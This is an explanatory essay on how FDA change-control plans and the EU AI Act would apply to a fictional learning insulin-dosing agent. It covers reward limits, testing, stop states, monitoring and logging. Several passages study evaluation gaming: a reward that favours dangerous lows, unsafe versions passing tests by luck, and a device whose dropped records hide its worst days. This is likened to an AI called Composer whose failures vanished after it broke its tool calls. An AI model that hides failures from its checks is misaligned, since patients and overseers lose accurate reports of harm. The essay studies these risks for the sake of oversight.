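Consider a fictional device that advises adults with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, on how much to inject before a meal. It uses a common formula:

dose = carbohydrate / R + (glucose − target) / F.

R is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and F is how much one unit lowers blood glucose. Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, R is 10, the patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 120 and F is 50. The dose is 60 / 10 + (180 - 120) / 50 = 7.2 units.

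A learning agent chooses R for each patient from their recent meals and glucose readings, and the company updates its policy every week. Clinical trials tested values of R from 8 to 14 and doses of up to 15 units. Software outside the agent enforces both ranges, so the advice for this meal can vary only between 5.5 and 8.7 units.

The reward is the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Suppose that under one policy, patients spend 70% of the day in this range and 0.5%, or about 7 minutes, below 54 mg/dL, where they may become confused or pass out. Under another, they spend 75% of the day in range but 3%, or about 43 minutes, below 54. The second policy gets more reward, but no doctor should accept it. The company therefore needs a separate limit on dangerous lows. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to consider how they will check that a gain on one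 measure doesn't bring an unacceptable loss on another.

Suppose the company wants to make four changes. The FDA's guidance has no insulin example, so the entries in the American column below are inferred from the guidance's other examples.

| Change | Under a US plan | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retune R between 8 and 14 | A plan could cover it | No new assessment if the company planned it at the first one |
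| Accept readings from a new sensor | A plan could cover a glucose sensor that meets stated requirements, but a new kind of signal would probably need review | The same, if the first assessment covered such sensors |
| Raise the maximum dose from 15 to 30 units | Probably needs a fresh review | Probably needs a new assessment, because it affects safety beyond the tested range |
| Advise children | Needs a fresh review | Needs a new assessment, because it alters the intended purpose |

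Retuning is the easiest change to approve because the patients, inputs and purpose stay the same, and the trials covered the whole tuning range. The company has to show that any policy that passes the tests is safe within these limits, but it doesn't have to predict which policy the agent will learn.

The closest FDA example to the sensor change is software that examines photographs of skin. Its plan allows new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but a heat-sensing camera needs a new submission. The insulin company could similarly write an accuracy requirement for new sensors into its plan. If a new sensor read 10% too high, a true glucose of 180 would appear as 198. The correction part of the dose would rise from 1.2 to 1.56 units, and the agent would also learn from the false readings. A heart-rate sensor would add a different kind of input, but the FDA allows plans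 to include limited additions of this kind, so the company might be able to argue for one.

It is less clear whether a plan could include a higher dose limit. In another FDA example, a cancer-imaging system comes packaged with a drug, and the manufacturer needs a new submission to use a different dosing regimen. The manufacturer hadn't put that regimen in its plan, so the example doesn't rule out a plan that includes a wider range. But the insulin company would need evidence from patients that the larger doses were safe. At the webinar, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said a change that needed a special exemption for a clinical study would probably be too significant for a plan.

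The company could plan to retrain the device for adults over 65, who already belong to the authorised population, but not for children, who don't. One unit of insulin might lower a small child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, compared with 50 in an adult, so the same dosing error would have three times the effect.

This device would be high-risk under the EU AI Act because the EU's medical-device rules require an outside assessment of software that guides treatment decisions. Those rules also have their own requirements for approving changes, so a change that doesn't need a new assessment under the AI Act may still need approval under the medical-device rules.

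### Can the tests keep up?

A weekly update schedule makes it hard to gather good evidence about each version. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious low in a given week, and the plan allows a new version to raise this to at most 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally safe version stays within the limit, the company needs about 12,000 patient-weeks of data on each version. With 3,000 users split evenly between two versions, this takes eight weeks, and the agent will have changed several times by then.

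Stored records can't fully replace a live test, because counterfactual evaluation needs random variation in past doses, and a company can safely randomise insulin only within a narrow range. Simulated patients can help, but the result depends on the simulator. The FDA asks companies whether testing on a database is enough to address the risks of each change.

Frequent tests also give bad versions more chances to pass. If an unsafe version has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck and the company tests such a version every week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.975⁵², or about 73%, assuming the tests are independent. Reusing the same test data is also a problem because developers gradually learn what scores well on it.

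Under one workable plan, the agent could update weekly within the range that the trials found safe, after passing a quick set of simulated cases. Every few months, the company would compare the current policy with the original on real patients and restore the original if the rate of serious lows had risen too far. The company could also update less often, since insulin needs may not change fast enough to justify weekly updates. This would mean fewer label revisions, because the FDA recommends updating the label to describe the changes the company has made.

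If the agent learned a separate policy for each patient, the company could not test every policy in this way, because a patient who eats three meals a day provides only 21 decisions a week. The company would have to test the learning procedure on many simulated and real patients, and rely on the hard limits to contain the policies it had never tested.

### Stopping it, and watching its data

When the insulin adviser is stopped, a safe state would be a fixed value of R that the patient's doctor has chosen, with a clear message that the learned advice is off. Stopping the adviser must not mean telling patients to take no insulin, which could kill them. The patient, the doctor and the company should all be able to switch to the fixed value. The phone has to store this value, because the patient may need it when the company's servers are down.

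The feedback loop in Article 15 could arise if the agent recommended doses that were too small for one group of patients. It would then collect little evidence about larger doses in that group and might never correct the error. The company could look for this by checking whether some groups spend much more time with high glucose than others.

Patients who stop using the device can also distort the data. Those who get bad advice may ignore it or stop recording their meals. The remaining data then come mostly from people for whom the device works well, and the average reward rises. Monitoring under Article 72 should therefore include people who stopped using the device, as well as reports of harm from patients and doctors.

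### Planning for what a learner will find

A company writes its plan before the agent has learned anything from real use. This seems to defeat the main purpose of letting an agent learn, which is that it may find something its makers didn't know.

Part of the answer is that a plan doesn't have to predict the policy. It can set a range and a test, as with R, and let the agent search within those limits. Even good discoveries have to wait for review if they fall outside the plan. The FDA gives the example of a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the monitor can also predict instability. That could save lives, but the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can make this claim, because the plan included no test for it.

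This reply is reasonable for discoveries that the company notices. The delay harms patients, but so would an untested prediction that doctors relied on. The reply is weaker for behaviour that nobody notices. Suppose the insulin device leaves days with missing readings out of its record, and patients who feel unwell tend to stop taking readings. The record would then omit the worst days of a policy that makes people unwell, much as Composer's failures disappeared when it broke its tool calls. Every version could pass the tests in the plan, because the tests would use the same incomplete data.

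The FDA expects companies to monitor their devices after each update. In its guidance, it asks how they will track harmful events for different versions, what they will do about previously unknown risks, and whether they can restore an earlier version. Article 72 of the EU AI Act has a similar aim. These duties make it more likely that someone will notice a problem, but the company still has to measure something that the reward and the original tests left out. In August 2026, the FDA was still seeking comments on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

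### Logs that comply but can't be replayed

Article 12 specifies what logs are for but, except for certain biometric systems, doesn't list what each entry must contain. The insulin company might record the time, the patient and the recommended dose, and argue that this lets people monitor the device. If a patient's blood sugar then fell dangerously low, an investigator would know that the device recommended 8.7 units but might not be able to find out why. Replaying the decision would also require the exact inputs, the policy version and any random draw. Microsoft's Decision Service recorded these for its own decisions.

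The Act's brevity makes sense because the same article has to work for exam graders, border checks and medical devices, and a list of log fields that suited one would be useless or intrusive for another. The EU puts such detail in technical standards, and the European Commission has asked the standards bodies to cover logging. But the logging standard isn't finished, and even when it is, companies will be free to comply in other ways.

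The general wording still requires logs to provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and to help people identify substantial modifications. If a policy changes weekly, a company probably can't meet this requirement without recording which version gave each piece of advice. A regulator could reasonably go further and argue that dosing advice should be reproducible. Nobody has tested that argument, because the obligation doesn't yet apply.

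The six-month minimum is also short for diabetes. Doctors often judge treatment with a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, and damage to the eyes or kidneys can take years to appear. Keeping records longer would take little storage. If 10,000 patients each ask for advice four times a day, the device makes 14.6 million recommendations a year, which would take up about 15 gigabytes at one kilobyte each.

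Privacy is a better reason to delete health records, and the Act makes the retention period subject to data-protection law. But the Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in the second year might find a description of every planned change to the insulin adviser but no record of the doses it had recommended.
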